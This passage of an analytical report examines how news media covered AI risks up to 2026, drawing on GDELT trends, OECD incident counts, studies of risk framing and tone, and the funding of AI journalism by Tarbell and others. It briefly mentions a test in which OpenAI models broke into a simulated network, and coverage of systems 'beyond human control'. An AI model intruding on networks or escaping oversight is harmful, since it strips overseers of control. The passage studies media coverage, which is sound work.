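Each period's peak was lower than the one before. Coverage of regulation declined more gradually, with a burst in January 2025 (1.52), when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The other peaks are harder to explain, because a busy month of AI news contains several events that could have triggered them.

*A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* describes a similar pattern in 141,509 articles from the two years after the chatbot's launch. An early surge driven by novelty was followed by steadier attention to institutions.

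A weaker frame doesn't necessarily mean fewer articles about risk, since the total amount of AI news may have grown. The totals from different studies don't settle the question, because the studies searched different outlets for different things and none of the totals is a count of articles about AI risk. Couaran and colleagues' collection averages about 25,400 articles a month. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025, or about 6,800 a month (JRC, 2025). *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyzes 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, or about 1,700 a month.

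The GDELT series ends in June 2026, so it doesn't include coverage of the July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is connected to the events of September.

### The OECD's count of incidents

Another way to follow the coverage is to count the harmful events the press reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, does this daily, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Language models then sort the events with AI tags. An "incident" is an event in which an AI system led to actual harm, and a "hazard" is one in which it could plausibly do so. A second pass classifies the articles,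 and the event takes whichever label most of them received.

Because the monitor counts events, fifty articles about one suicide linked to a chatbot should add one to the total. But the monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, and later ones may be counted as a separate event, so a long-running scandal can count more than once.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes made up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and some made up a shrinking share. A theme whose share shrank may still have had as many reports as before.

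The monitor's monthly additions have grown recently. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put them at about 330 in 2025. They reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which draws on Stanford's AI Index.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used the same monitor's data up to October 2024 and found about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. The OECD changed its classifier in November 2024 and began relabeling older entries, which is a more likely explanation for the lower 2025 figure of 330 than a fall of more than half in reported incidents within a year. The paper's worst-case forecast of more than 2,500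 a month by 2030 uses the data from before this change.

### Count and share

According to a notice on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". In a conference presentation in January, the OECD (2026) described the share as stable while the number rose. The two descriptions differ slightly, perhaps because they cover different periods.

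Suppose that in one month the monitor finds 100 incidents among 10,000 AI events, a share of 1%. Some years later, monthly incidents have grown 3.5-fold, to 350, and AI events have grown fourfold, to 40,000. The share has fallen by an eighth, to 0.875%, even though readers have more incidents to read about.

A company could cite the share to argue that alarm is overdone, and a campaigner could cite the count to argue that harm is growing rapidly. Neither figure measures AI's place on the media agenda, which depends on how much coverage AI gets relative to other issues. If the total amount of news in the example stayed the same, incidents would take up 3.5 times as much of it as before, even though their share of AI news fell.

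Both figures also fail to measure the risk to a person who uses AI. Calculating that risk would require dividing by the number of users or conversations. If chatbot conversations grew tenfold while harmful ones grew 3.5-fold, the average conversation would have become safer.

### Attention and harm

Incident counts drawn from news rise when more harm occurs, and also when journalists look harder for it. The OECD's definition of a hazard strengthens the second effect, because a warning can qualify. If prominent people issue more warnings and reporters cover them, the total can rise even if no AI system has done anything new. On December 1, 2026, the monitor logged as a hazard a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. According to the entry, no harm had occurred. Another entry from that day, labeled an incident, combined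 real cyberattacks in Canada with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

The AI Incident Database, a separate collection that relies on public submissions, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Press coverage influences what it records. According to its roundup for February to April, deepfake scams "remain prominent in reporting and are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends" (AI Incident Database, 2026). The influence also runs the other way, as the roundup mentions a *Guardian* article on deepfake fraud that used the database's previous analysis.

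Counting incidents also hides their size. In January 2026, TIME cited an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour. A database might record that as one incident, the same as one fraud using a cloned voice.

Harms that develop slowly may never be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three collections including the OECD's, and concluded that harms surface most readily when they are visible or alarming. A sexual deepfake at a school produces a complaint, perhaps a police report, and a news story, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may produce none of these because there is no single event to report.

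*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using methods from disease tracking to separate changes in harm from changes in attention. It converts raw incident counts into rates using estimates of how many people are exposed to a type of system, and corrects for reporting delays of days or months. It also uses Google search data to identify spikes in reporting that come from public interest. This last step is the riskiest because people also search more when a danger has grown, and a model that treats every burst of searching as mere attention could remove part of the increase it was meant to detect.

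### What keyword searches miss

Most of these figures start with a list of search terms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* uses about 38, including "chatbot", "deepfake" and "predictive policing". The list also includes "virtual reality", which will bring in reviews of video games. It lacks "superintelligence" and "extinction", so a search would find a column on either only if the column used another term on the list. Most such columns probably do, but a headline or a short broadcast item may not.

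Searches also return many duplicates and irrelevant articles. Ryazanov and colleagues started with 15,539 articles and discarded 4,827 as duplicates or near-duplicates. They discarded another 4,525 because the web page mentioned AI only outside the article text. These removals cut the collection by more than half.

Changes in vocabulary are a harder problem when comparing decades. Fast and Horvitz's three search terms would have missed a 1980s article on "expert systems" or a 2012 article on "machine learning" that never used the words "artificial intelligence". As writers came to call more kinds of software AI, the count would have risen even if coverage of that software had not. A list of generative AI terms is too narrow and would miss most of what the press wrote about Musk's and Hawking's warnings in 2014.

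Stories about regulation are especially easy to miss this way because the list includes neither "data center" nor "algorithm". A report on a state's data center bill may discuss electricity prices and water without mentioning AI, and a report on a bill about insurers may refer only to "algorithms".

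## Which AI risks are reported, and in what tone?

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied which AI dangers news articles describe in 27 countries. They searched GDELT for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and found about 1.2 million. They then kept only articles from national news outlets whose political leaning had been rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Paywalls and dead links made most of the remaining articles inaccessible, which left 42,853.

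GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI. It summarized each negative effect, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, starting from a list of risks drawn from government and company policies. The list had no category for existential risk, so they added one, along with 15 others. GPT-4o then sorted the remaining summaries.

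| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
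| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

These percentages are shares of the articles that mentioned at least one negative effect, and they add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several risks. The 7.2% for existential risk comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the initial 42,853. Human extinction alone probably had a smaller share, since the category also includes wars that start because people lose control of AI systems.

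GPT-4o was not very good at sorting the summaries. Its average score against the human coders was 0.60, where 1 is perfect, and it put about 15% of the 1,060 summaries in a plainly irrelevant category. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six broad categories, out of twelve, in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the cases that people found. The ranking is probably right about the large gaps, such as the one between job losses and extinction, but the order of content safety and existential risk could easily be wrong. The six categories they dropped include AI governance, the one closest to regulation.

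Societal risks were the most commonly reported in every region, followed by legal risks. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles from Europe, 9.0% from the Middle East and 6.7% from North America, and Africa had the lowest share. These figures cover free English-language news sites, which serve a minority of readers in much of Europe and the Middle East. The sample had no articles from Latin America.

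### The same coverage in different categories

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same three researchers, covered six countries using the same database and period but a different list of risks. It took the list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications into seven broad domains. GPT-4o scored 0.90 against human coding of 300 summaries, perhaps partly because seven categories are easier to tell apart than the 31 in the other study. The table covers four of the seven domains and gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each one. As before, all the articles described at least one negative effect.

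| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

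Economic harms were the most commonly reported risk in the United States and South Africa, and misuse was the most common in the other four countries. The researchers suggest that discrimination got more attention in South Africa and Israel because of the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East. They didn't test this, and they say they lack the local expertise to interpret each country's coverage. Privacy was the only one of the seven kinds of risk whose share didn't differ significantly between countries.

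The MIT list puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", together with more ordinary faults such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. That category appeared in 20.0% of the US articles on AI's harms, but the figure doesn't measure coverage of catastrophe alone. The 27-country study counted existential risk separately and found it in about a third as many North American articles. Environmental harm ranked last in that study, at 1.9%, but it belongs to one of the two largest categories in the US articles because the MIT list combines it with jobs and inequality.

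### Left- and right-leaning outlets

Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8%. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risk more often, in 2.4% of their articles compared with 0.7%. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as least biased reported less on nearly every risk than outlets at either end of the political spectrum.

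Some of the more striking figures for partisan outlets come from very few articles. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of their articles, the highest share for any group, and societal risk in 61.5%. Those percentages would match 3 and 8 articles out of 13, and the researchers call these outlets only marginally present in the sample.

The American part of the six-country study is a better guide, with 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. Right-leaning outlets published only 5.8% of them, but that is still more than 450 articles. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning outlets. For discrimination and toxicity, the shares were 36.1% and 24.9%.

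Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets did, but the two sides meant different things by it. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of color, and that ChatGPT's training on Wikipedia could skew its answers against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of color, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a facial recognition error. The two sides also differed on misuse, which included governments using AI to "push a leftist agenda" in right-leaning coverage and people using AI to spread far-right conspiracy theories in left-leaning coverage. Two outlets with the same percentages in this study could therefore be warning their readers about different harms.

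Right-center outlets mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm in 40.2% of their articles, the highest share of any group. The share in right-leaning outlets was only 25.7%, and right-center outlets were closer to the left on this point than to the outlets further right.

In covering AI safety, left-leaning outlets focused on unreliable products, while right-leaning outlets wrote about systems that could "annihilat[e] humankind". This matches the result from the 27 countries, but the two studies share many of the same articles, so they aren't independent evidence. The pattern may not have lasted, since Bonilla and Graham, who attacked the extinction coverage of September 2026, were both writing for conservative outlets.

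### North American caution

An article can mention risks such as job losses and still be enthusiastic about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to capture the overall lesson of a story. They collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 came from the same keyword search but were mainly about something else, and served as a comparison.

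Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce it to two or three keywords. They counted words such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" as caution, and words such as "progress", "efficiency" and "growth" as innovation. Caution was 15.1 percentage points more common in North American stories about AI than in those from the other regions.

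Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American newspapers were more cautious about AI in particular or more negative in general. The models had also labeled each article positive, neutral or negative. For articles about AI, the estimated chance of a negative label was 33.1% in North America and between 12.8% and 14.7% in the other regions. For the comparison articles, it was 40.8% in North America, again well above the other regions. When they compared only articles with the same label, the gap in caution shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They concluded that most of the gap reflects a generally more negative tone in North American news.

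That conclusion is plausible, but their measure of negativity weakens the case for it. The researchers asked the models how each story represented AI, not how negative the story was as a whole. Comparing only articles with the same label therefore removes differences in attitude toward AI, which are part of what the researchers wanted to explain. The comparison articles don't fully solve the problem, because the models answered the same question about them. A better test would apply a general measure of tone to articles unrelated to AI, such as reports on housing or sport.

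The remaining 5.0-point gap also varied by region. After the adjustment, Middle Eastern newspapers were about as cautious as North American ones, while Indian and especially Chinese newspapers remained less cautious. One of the two Chinese titles, *China Daily*, is state-run, so its optimism may partly reflect government policy. The North American sample consists of three US newspapers and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. No single newspaper produced the gap, which stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when the researchers left out each one in turn.

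This study's measure of caution covers much more than fear of catastrophe. A story that praised a bank for its transparency about AI could count as cautious, because "transparency" is on the study's word list. This helps explain why North American newspapers were the most cautious among the four regions in this study, even though the 27-country study found that North American outlets mentioned existential risk less often than outlets in Europe or the Middle East.

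### Does the press hype AI?

Nielsen concludes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that coverage tends to follow the industry and often takes its claims at face value. Nielsen, who wrote the review as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, argues that research mostly contradicts a common complaint in the technology industry, that the press is relentlessly negative about AI and obsessed with killer robots. The review cites a 2018 study by the institute in which nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices in the country's established media. Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, who reviewed 30 studies, reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

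Two studies of leading newspapers found less hype than this suggests. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had human coders read 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Few articles used grandiose language about AI, and more described it as a disappointment. More than half discussed its shortcomings. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

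João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, which summarizes their work, they found more criticism and uncertainty in the coverage than people who accuse the press of hype suggest. All three newspapers warned that AI resembles nuclear weapons, but they also tended to present AI as inevitable, with only its course still open. Such coverage can leave readers thinking that nobody could choose not to build it. Magalhães argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of the large technology companies.

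In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) examined 498 articles from 2025 that linked AI to a Danish company. They classed 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative. The three are journalists who did the study as fellows of the Constructive Institute in Aarhus, which promotes journalism that looks for solutions as well as problems.

### Why the studies disagree

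The choice of outlet explains much of the disagreement. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles they studied and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. But nearly half of the articles came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which is written for business readers, and its figures were 58% and 27%. The figures were 38% and 43% at the *New York Times*, and 29% and 50% at the *Washington Post*. If each newspaper counted equally, the averages would be about 42% and 40%.

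The Danish study found the same pattern. In trade media, such as magazines for engineers and car dealers, 54% of articles were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in national news media. The general press in both countries was thus fairly evenly divided, and business and trade outlets made the total look favorable in both studies. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product were also much more favorable than the rest.

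The studies also cover different periods, so they can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Most of the research behind Nielsen's review predates generative AI, and Nielsen notes that early work on British headlines about generative AI found them alternating between promise and danger. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year when AI coverage had fallen below its 2019 level and ChatGPT didn't yet exist, so the restraint they found may be specific to that period. Ryazanov and colleagues found that language about danger became more common after ChatGPT's launch, which fits the idea that tone changed with the technology.

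Coverage probably depends on the country, since Piper and Pearman applied one method to several regions and found large differences, but how much it depends is harder to say. The Danish study can't show that Danes are more optimistic than Americans, because its search required a link to a Danish company. This brought in many stories about business plans and left out most stories about schools, elections or war. Within the Danish sample, 72% of articles about economy and operations were positive, while those about regulation leaned negative.

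Coding rules may have the largest effect on the tone a study reports. Vestergaard and colleagues judged tone from the headline and subheading alone, so a cheerful headline above a skeptical article counted as positive. In their first trial, all three coders agreed on the tone of only 25% of the articles. Agreement rose in a second trial, after they reduced the scale from five values to three. But both trials used the same ten articles, so the coders' familiarity with them may explain part of the increase.

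Their rules also classed "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as a negative headline. It is bad news for builders, but it assumes that the technology works and that they should have bought it. Articles about companies that made little or no use of AI were the most negative group, at 78%. Some of the negative coverage was therefore closer to advertising for AI than to criticism of it.

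The word "hype" causes the most confusion, because the same article can be an example of hype under one definition and evidence against it under another. Vicsek and colleagues require both extravagant optimism and a rise in coverage, so an article predicting doom can't count. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) treats predictions of doom as hype, and argues that the technology industry persuaded the press to "hyperventilate over hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" in September 2026. In Bode's view, warnings of extinction exaggerate what AI can do, just as promises of a golden age would.

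A third, still broader use of "hype" appears in *AI Hype in Journalism Visibility, Power, and the Politics of Media Narratives* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*. It describes hype as a system rooted in the norms of journalism and digital media and in the standing of technical experts. Counting excited articles could hardly refute that claim, since a sober article can also be part of such a system.

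These differences explain much of the dispute. Business and trade media have been favorable to AI, while the general newspapers in these studies were more evenly divided and seldom used extravagant language. The figures for tone don't settle Nielsen's separate charge that coverage is uncritical, because an article can be both negative and uncritical, as when a reporter repeats a company's frightening claim about its own model without checking it.

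### The fall in positive coverage in 2026

The academic samples that cover several countries end in 2024 or earlier. The main figures for 2026 come from CARMA, a commercial firm that measures media coverage for companies and public relations departments. Its report on the first half of the year, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), analyzed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Positive articles made up 47% of the total, down from 57% in 2025, and negative ones rose by 15 percentage points to 28%.

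CARMA's next report covered 3,481 articles from July to September. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), an article for a public relations trade site, gives its main results. Positive coverage fell again, to 32%. The share of coverage framing AI as a risk or harm reached 41%, up from 28% in 2025 and 33% in the first half of 2026. In September, fear and concern overtook excitement for the first time in CARMA's measure of emotional language.

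If CARMA coded all three periods the same way, these numbers show a real change in tone. Between the first half of the year and the third quarter, positive coverage fell by 15 points while "balanced" coverage rose by 20, from 12% to 32%. Negative and purely factual articles together must then have fallen from 41% to 36%. Articles that gave both sides seem to have replaced most of the lost positive coverage.

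The 41% risk share needs similar care, because risk and opportunity add up to 100% in CARMA's comparison. The share could have risen because outlets wrote less about benefits, even if they published no more warnings.

Sanchis reports that loss of human oversight was the most prominent risk in news coverage in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. Military uses of AI got much more coverage after conflict broke out between the United States and Iran. According to Doglu, the third-quarter report found that the Hugging Face incident in July began as a cybersecurity story and grew into one about systems beyond human control.

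CARMA benefits from findings that make its clients feel they need advice, and both reports offer lessons for communications staff, but it has no obvious reason to prefer gloomy results to cheerful ones. Doglu says the trade site did not re-measure the figures. One large story also affects a quarter's figures more than a half-year's, and this quarter included both the July incident and September's extinction coverage. The fall from 47% to 32% could be the start of a lasting change or the effect of an exceptional summer.

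### Whether the tone is warranted

Content analysis can show that an article presents AI as dangerous, but judging whether coverage is too alarmed or too calm requires evidence about the danger itself. Piper and Pearman describe North American coverage as having a negativity bias, but their figures would be the same if North American reporters had judged the risks correctly and newspapers elsewhere had been too optimistic.

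The 7.2% share for existential risk is also hard to judge. It will seem excessive to someone who thinks extinction from AI is practically impossible, and far too small to someone who puts the chance at one in ten. Agreeing on the probability wouldn't determine the right share either, since newspapers also have reasons to cover smaller harms that are already happening.

A balanced tone is an unreliable standard for the same reason. If the evidence strongly favors one side, an article that gives both sides equal weight misleads its readers through false balance, but it still counts as balanced in a classification such as CARMA's. The rise in balanced coverage in 2026 may mean that reporters became more careful, or that they started quoting one enthusiast and one critic in every story.

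Researchers can sometimes check coverage against outside evidence. Vestergaard and colleagues cite European Commission statistics showing that 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025, so 58% did not. Only 27 of the 498 articles they studied, or about 5%, were mainly about companies that used little or no AI. Non-use is rarely news, so a gap between the two figures is expected, but a reader of this coverage could easily have concluded that nearly every Danish company had adopted AI. No comparable statistic exists for the chance of losing control of AI. For that risk, a researcher can check whether an article describes a laboratory test accurately and mentions the test conditions, which takes longer than labeling the article's tone.

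## Who supplies the stories and pays for the reporting?

A reporter who wants to describe a laboratory test of an AI model accurately usually needs help from the people who ran the test. Many of them work for the company that built the model or for a group that wants stricter laws. Both want coverage, and they can influence it by choosing what to give reporters, when, and on what terms.

### What sources give reporters

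A company can send a press release to everyone, or it can hold an embargoed briefing, where it shows some reporters a product or study in advance and they agree to publish nothing before a set time. The extra days let a reporter read a long technical document properly. But the company chooses which reporters get that time, and outside experts may not have seen the document when a reporter calls them. When a dozen outlets then publish in the same hour, an editor could easily mistake the coverage for growing interest in the story.

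A source gives an exclusive to a single outlet, which has good reason to display it prominently because no rival has it. The source can also choose a reporter who is likely to be sympathetic. The extinction coverage of September 2026 also came from an exclusive.

Access to executives is scarce, and a reporter who depends on interviews with them risks losing it by writing a harsh article. But giving journalists access can also bring a company bad publicity. In February 2023 Microsoft let a group of testers, including journalists, try its new Bing chatbot before the general public. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a disturbing conversation with it, under a headline saying the chatbot "creeped me out". According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Microsoft's chief technology officer called the article one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

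Leaks give reporters information that companies would rather hide. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Vox investigation that revealed OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, which the company promptly changed. Leakers have their own motives and choose which documents to hand over.

Advocacy groups give reporters open letters, polls and people to quote. A list of experts who will answer the phone helps a reporter who has two hours to file. But the group decides who is on the list, and reporters who keep using it will keep quoting the same few people.

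### Industry as the largest source

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the British study that found most AI articles were about industry news, also examined the articles' sources. Across eight months of reporting by six mainstream news outlets, industry supplied more of the sources than any other group, though not a majority.

The two results are connected because the choice of story largely determines the sources. An article about a new product, for example, will naturally quote the company that makes it. Sources also matter for tone, as Vicsek and colleagues found when they compared articles that quoted only developers or vendors with the rest.

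The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* concluded that the coverage presented AI mainly as a private commercial matter and so undercut the role of public action. Bennett's theory of indexing suggests one reason for this, which is that companies may fill the space when officials have little to say about a technology, and few companies will bring up a law that nobody has proposed.

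Sorting sources by employer can understate industry's influence. A professor who also works part-time for an AI company, or whose laboratory depends on grants from one, would count as an academic. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, examines academic experts.

The 2018 figures describe the British press about four years before ChatGPT, so they don't show how industry's share of sources has changed since then. It may have fallen, because legislators now debate AI bills and safety researchers appear regularly in the news, or risen, because AI companies have far more products to announce.

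### How many journalists cover AI?

Sources have more influence when few reporters have the time or knowledge to check what they say. In early 2025, Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American nonprofit, estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 covered it part-time, excluding the reporters Tarbell was paying. The figures appear in *The Case for Journalism on AI*, by one of Hashim's colleagues.

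The post gives no method for the estimate, and Tarbell, which raises money to train AI reporters, has an interest in a low number. Twenty is also hard to believe as a worldwide count, given how many trade magazines and non-English newspapers cover technology. It may be closer to the number of specialists at well-known English-language outlets. According to the post, AI was one of the few subjects on which newsrooms were trying to expand, so the number has probably grown since.

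A modest fellowship program could noticeably change the size of this workforce, even if Hashim's estimate was several times too low. Tarbell's 2025 class had 16 fellows, who would have made up 44% of the total if added to 20 full-time reporters, and still about 14% if added to 100.

### Grants and fellowships

Tarbell fellows train for three months and then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, and past hosts including *TIME*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review*. The arrangement gives newsrooms that are cutting staff a reporter at almost no cost.

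In October 2026 the Tarbell Center began funding whole teams. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the center would spend $10 million by the end of 2027 and described it as close to the AI safety movement. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, listed the first two grants as $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by Roose and Casey Newton in partnership with NPR. The fund's priorities include AI policy, lobbying, incidents, jobs and China, as well as AI's "transformative potential". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported that the center's earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and totaled about $400,000 over four years.

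Most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records almost $26 million from 11 funders since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. The foundation distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who signed the 2023 extinction statement and was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another billionaire who funds work on AI risk, gave 8% of the total.

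Objections began in late 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Briceno's (2026) Fox News article, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, accused *TIME* and The Verge of not telling readers about the funding. Crozier's (2026) *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published three days after the alarming newscasts of September 14, extended the accusation to organizations that warn about AI.

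Tarbell responds that it has one firewall between its donors and its work, and another between itself and the newsrooms. It names every donor of more than $10,000. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, told Semafor in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Crosson also accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the center's work. Roose says that Newton's newsletter had worked with Tarbell before and that the center didn't interfere. His testimony is useful, though his show receives $480,000.

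Disclosure is the weaker part of the arrangement. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support, as Abu-Fadel notes, but readers learn of it only if the newsroom agrees. NBC News did disclose it in at least one difficult case, when its Tarbell fellow reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics. Those critics included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and NBC told readers that the institute was one of Tarbell's funders.

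In November 2026, the *New York Times* hired Jasmine Sun to write about AI for its opinion section. The next day, it published Sun's essay about what Anthropic's employees believe, and Anthropic set the price of its first public share offering. Sun had received $50,000 earlier in the year from a residency at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization whose Anthropic shares were soon worth more than $55 million. The essay didn't mention the payment. These details come from the financial website ZeroHedge, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026). Omidyar Network replied that its residents have full editorial autonomy. Tarbell, which had also funded Sun, said it had paid for a different article, about data centers, which did disclose the grant. Phoenix found no direct evidence that an investor had interfered.

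Tarbell isn't neutral either. It publishes Transformer, a newsletter whose editor called on November 9 for Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. A newsletter may hold opinions, but Tarbell also pays for other outlets' reporting on the AI industry, so readers have good reason to want that funding disclosed.

### Funders with other views

Some funders of AI reporting do not worry about extinction. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, announced nine new fellows in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. The fellows will report on data centers, surveillance and governments' use of AI, in countries including Malawi, Colombia and India. The center accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants.

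The Pulitzer Center therefore has a view about which risks matter, just as Tarbell's donors do. It also requires each fellow to plan how communities and policymakers will use the findings, which brings the work closer to advocacy than an ordinary newsroom assignment is. But it has much less money to spend. Each of the nine fellows gets up to $25,000, for a total of at most $225,000, which is less than Tarbell's single grant to NPR's team.

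OpenAI has so far given newsrooms more money than either program has. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) puts its cash gifts to American newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, far more than Microsoft's or Google's. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative outlet ProPublica, has consulted for two of the organizations that pass this money on. Much of the funding helps newsrooms use AI, which Tofel doesn't object to. He worries that OpenAI sees the gifts as marketing that could "blunt any impulses toward regulation", and that recipients will hesitate to investigate a company that supports them.

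Even so, Tofel opposes vetting donors by their politics, because a newsroom that bans some donors gives people reason to doubt that it can cover them fairly, and it seems to endorse the donors it accepts. He would rather newsrooms name the AI company behind a grant, not just the intermediary, and spend more on investigating the industry.

Tofel is less troubled by wealthy individuals' donations, partly because he expects many donors with different motives. That argument doesn't apply well to Tarbell, which gets almost nine-tenths of its money from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. If the foundation withdrew, Tarbell would probably have to shrink, even if its firewalls protect editorial control.

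There are general rules for managing these relationships. AP, the wire service, reviews each foundation's commitment to editorial independence before taking its money and says it will not negotiate control over its journalism. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, released a model policy for funders, described in Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*. The policy addresses cases where a foundation's donors or board members have ties to organizations covered by newsrooms the foundation funds.

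### Has the money changed coverage?

The Washington Examiner's review doesn't show that donors have influenced the fellows' coverage. Fellows who cover AI will naturally write about safety and regulation, and the review didn't compare them with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Some of its examples also fall outside the donors' special concerns, including deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centers, which journalists with no connection to Tarbell cover constantly.

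The review also mentions a different explanation, that negative headlines attract more readers. Freethink gives an example from the *Guardian*, where a writer said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Editors without grant money would have the same incentive to run negative stories.

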